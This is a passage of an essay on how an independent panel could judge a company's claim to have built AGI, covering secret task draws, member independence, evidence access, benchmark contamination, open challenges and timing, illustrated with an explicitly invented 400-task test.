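In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) distrusts any set of questions chosen in advance, because developers end up tuning their models to it. In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of remote work that is not disclosed in advance, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

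A panel can keep its tasks secret and still use fixed criteria if it publishes its catalogue, its method of drawing tasks and its pass mark, and conceals only the draw. The amount of work is harder to limit. A single job chosen by a single judge is too small a sample, but if each of 1,420 tasks took three days, the human comparison alone would take 4,260 working days, or more than sixteen years for one person.

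Fixing the rules early is still worthwhile, even if the first version is imperfect. If the panel could lower its pass mark to 78% after seeing the hypothetical result, the system would pass on the same evidence.

### Members the claimant did not choose

Every laboratory in the field already recognized the authority of the unions that appoint the element panels. Nobody has that authority in AI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the two companies intended to appoint their 2025 panel themselves. Two parties with opposed interests can choose fair judges for their own dispute, but that gives competitors and the public little reason to accept the result.

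Several people have since proposed other bodies, though none is quite a panel on AGI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) includes a draft plan for an independent foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, that would judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems and publish its reasons. An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date and a number, and either show that someone had used or independently tested the power to stop the system or admit that nobody had. Its members would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. The plan rules out evaluating models, so the foundation could not judge the invented claim. But its mixed membership would suit a capability panel, because people who run offices know things about office work that AI researchers do not.

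The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* concerns a more ambitious plan, whose main proposals, according to Fair Observer, are a global observatory, international certification and an agency dedicated to AGI. Certification is the closest of these to what an arbiter does. It would still need a criterion, and governments that sponsor their own AI companies would have an interest in who received the first certificate.

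Appointment by an international body does not guarantee independence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* says it has no proof of capture, but calls for each member of the UN's panel to itemise their interests instead of the panel acknowledging conflicts in general. The European Union already requires something similar. Under *Article 68* of its AI Act, every expert on the EU's scientific panel must publicly declare their interests, keep data confidential and take no instructions from anyone.

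An AGI panel could adopt those rules immediately. It would also need an appointing body with no stake in the verdict, such as a group of scientific academies, and funding that does not come from the claimant under review. Graders should follow the same rules as members. In the invented test, if nine of the 328 successes were marked too leniently, the true score would be below 80%.

### Access to evidence

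The element panels could mostly work from published papers. DARPA can demand confidential designs because companies accept that condition when they take its money. An AI company does not have to show a panel anything, and OpenAI's outside assessors see what the company agrees to show them.

A score alone can conceal how many attempts were made to get it. Suppose that the company had run the invented test itself, and that its system's true success rate was exactly 80%. By chance, that system would score 82% or more on 400 tasks about 17% of the time. If the company had privately tested four equally good versions, each on a different sample of 400 tasks, and reported only the best result, the reported score would be 82% or more over half the time.

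Leaked tasks would have a similar effect. If 40 of the 400 had been in the system's training data and it completed all 40, then it completed 288 of the other 360, which is exactly 80%.

The panel needs a full record of attempts, the exact version of the system, and a way to search the training data for its tasks. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend tasks the system has not seen and an independent audit of both the tasks and the results. However, the tasks are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the company's servers, because those servers receive every task during the test. The panel would have to run the model on hardware it controls or write new tasks for each retest.

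A panel that could read a system's code would still need to test the system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a formal argument that no computer program can examine every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. The same limit applies to a system that tries to certify itself. AGI will therefore have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which can check any formal proof. A panel can still test one system and state how often its method goes wrong, because it does not have to judge every possible system.

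The necessary change is to have the company sign a contract, before the test, that guarantees this access. If the company refuses, the panel should decline to rule and say publicly why. The company could still announce an AGI, but readers would know that it had refused to guarantee access.

### Fit between test and claim

Tests of ability hardly ever match a claim exactly, as a theorem can (although OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem did not). Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models. A test may look appropriate, for example, without covering every important aspect of the ability. The invented catalogue would have that fault if it contained no telephone calls.

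Even good tests may not support a broad conclusion when combined. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how people move from a benchmark score to a general ability, then to a product's performance, then to the quality of work after human review. Each step may have a sound study behind it, but the studies may concern different systems, tasks or users, so their findings cannot simply be linked. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of the tools' design. A later evaluation found hallucinations in responses to more than 17% of queries.

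The invented company would be tempted to make the same kind of leap. Its result concerns single tasks from a catalogue. To claim that the system can do an office job, the company would have to show that it can manage several such tasks at once for months and notice when one no longer matters. To claim that it can do "most economically valuable work", the company would also need evidence from work outside offices. To promise savings, it would need evidence about what customers spend on correcting mistakes.

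The number of tasks may also exaggerate the amount of evidence. If the 400 tasks were 100 groups of four near-copies, and the system always succeeded or failed on all four in a group, the panel would have only 100 independent results. The 95% interval would widen to about 74% to 90%.

The 80% mark also means little without a human comparison. Burnell and colleagues recommend having people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. A system that completed 82% of the tasks would be well behind experienced staff who completed 95%, but ahead of staff who completed 75%.

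A panel can fix much of this by writing the claim itself. It should publish one sentence that states what the evidence supports, require the company to use it when citing the ruling, and list the further steps that nobody has tested. This is one of the easiest changes to make, and it would have helped with most of the disputed announcements in other fields.

### Open challenge

IBM could challenge Google's estimate because it had the circuits, the skill and a reason to try. AI companies also have many skilled rivals with a reason to challenge their claims. Anyone can test a public model, but outsiders cannot examine one that a company keeps for itself.

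Critics can't object to tasks they haven't seen, so the panel can allow an open challenge by publishing the 400 tasks and the system's answers once the test is over. Publishing them gives up little secrecy if the company's servers have already received the tasks. A second set, drawn in the same way and kept in reserve, would allow a retest.

Critics would also need to show that the sample was biased, that graders had made mistakes, that people had helped the system, or that it did worse on a fresh random sample. A list of failures would not by itself contradict a claimed success rate of 82%, because a system with that true rate should still fail about 180 of every 1,000 tasks.

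The company would ask for another 1,020 tasks to reach 1,420. One such extension is reasonable if the rules allowed for it from the start. But if the company can ask for more tasks whenever it falls short and stop as soon as it passes, it will eventually pass by luck. The panel has to set the largest permitted sample in advance and make the pass rule stricter for each extra look at the results.

### Waiting

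The Clay Institute can wait two years because its theorems will not change in the meantime, but AI systems change much faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 28 points while a panel spent two years reaching a ruling. The original GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, so the system being judged would probably end up further behind the leader than GPT-4 was behind GPT-5.

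Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models held the top score on the index, for an average of 53 days each. Some may not have been better than the model they displaced, since the uncertainty in a score is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models. The index does not measure AGI, but it gives a fair idea of how quickly a verdict would lose its practical use. The verdict might still matter for credit or for an old contract.

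A shorter procedure would suit these claims better. It would start with a challenge period, a fixed time in which outsiders may try to refute a claim before the panel rules on it. The panel would then publish a provisional ruling, which would stand unless specified kinds of new evidence overturned it. These might be leaked tasks, undisclosed human help, serious grading errors and a failed retest. If the panel took 30 days to run its test and allowed 60 for challenges, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 3.5 points in that time.

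This has drawbacks. Critics would miss some mistakes within 60 days, since the first completed simulations of Sycamore took much longer to appear. Journalists would tend to drop the word "provisional". Rivals might flood the panel with weak objections, and someone would have to pay for the reserve tasks and the computing. If a contract transferred billions of dollars on the day of a provisional ruling, reversing the transfer could be almost impossible, so the contract should delay it for about a year.

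Before the first claim arrives, the appointing body, not the panel, should set the length of each stage, in line with what Douglas and colleagues concluded about delays.

### Published reasons, revision and credit

Publishing reasons is probably the easiest safeguard to carry over. A panel can publish the score, its interval, the system version, the tools used, the number of attempts and the members' interests without revealing how the model works. It should also publish disagreements. Tech Policy Press criticised the UN panel for presenting a consensus among forty experts with only the caveat that "no member endorses every point". If two members of an AGI panel think the catalogue omits an important kind of work, readers need to know what it is.

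New evidence should be able to overturn an old ruling, but a new criterion should, as Aguilera Briones recommends, apply only to later claims. Otherwise a panel could turn a known failure into a pass by moving the threshold. Little harm follows when a chemical element keeps its name after the credit for discovering it moves, but a company would keep using a "verified" label in its advertising. Its agreement with the panel should therefore require it to stop if the ruling is overturned.

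To assign credit, the panel could adapt the discovery profiles that element panels wrote. A profile for an AI claim would name the exact system or systems, the software around them, the people who wrote instructions or chose among answers, and the earlier research that mattered most. It should not credit a public model with the work of an internal one. These profiles would require dated logs that the panel can read. Companies can easily keep such logs but may resist sharing them.

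Scores would often not settle which company was first. If a second company's system completed 83% of another 400 tasks, the panel could not tell which system was better, because luck alone often produces a one-point gap. If both systems had cleared the threshold, the panel could decide by when each company submitted its complete evidence, as the current rules for new elements normally do.

### The case against a single verdict

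Some researchers think that nobody should rule on AGI. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after the release of o3 in 2025, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. It argues that AGI has no capability threshold of special significance, and that its economic effects will take decades because businesses, laws and working habits have to change first. On this view, a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

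According to the essay, each of the three usual kinds of definition also has a fault. A definition based on a system's economic effects describes the world as much as the system. For example, an AI cannot outperform medical researchers if people rightly refuse to let it run large experiments on patients. People would therefore know only in retrospect whether the system had qualified. If a definition concerns how the system thinks, outsiders cannot observe whether the system meets it. If it relies on benchmark scores, developers will improve the scores without necessarily making their systems more useful.

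The policy researcher Helen Toner suggests that people name the specific change they expect to matter. Her examples include AI that does all AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar list, with separate entries for systems that could cause a pandemic and systems that could attack critical infrastructure. They note that some of these could arrive before AGI and others after it. Even Sam Altman, in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

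The main reply, from Aguilera Briones, is that contracts, regulations and investment decisions often depend on a yes or a no. If no independent body gives an answer, people may have to rely on the company's own. A declaration can also have consequences, as in the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

AI Snake Oil seems to be right about the word "AGI", but its argument does not count against rulings on narrower thresholds. The essay says that early warning of AI systems that can improve themselves is important, and somebody would have to judge whether a system had reached that point. A panel could rule on such thresholds one at a time, finding each claim "shown", "shown to be false" or "not shown". The invented company would receive "not shown", along with its score and the number of tasks needed to settle the matter.

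If a contract or law needs a single answer, its drafters can define AGI as a combination of narrower rulings, such as a pass in all ten domains. They would then have to make each test far more reliable, or accept that four in ten systems that deserved to pass might fail overall.
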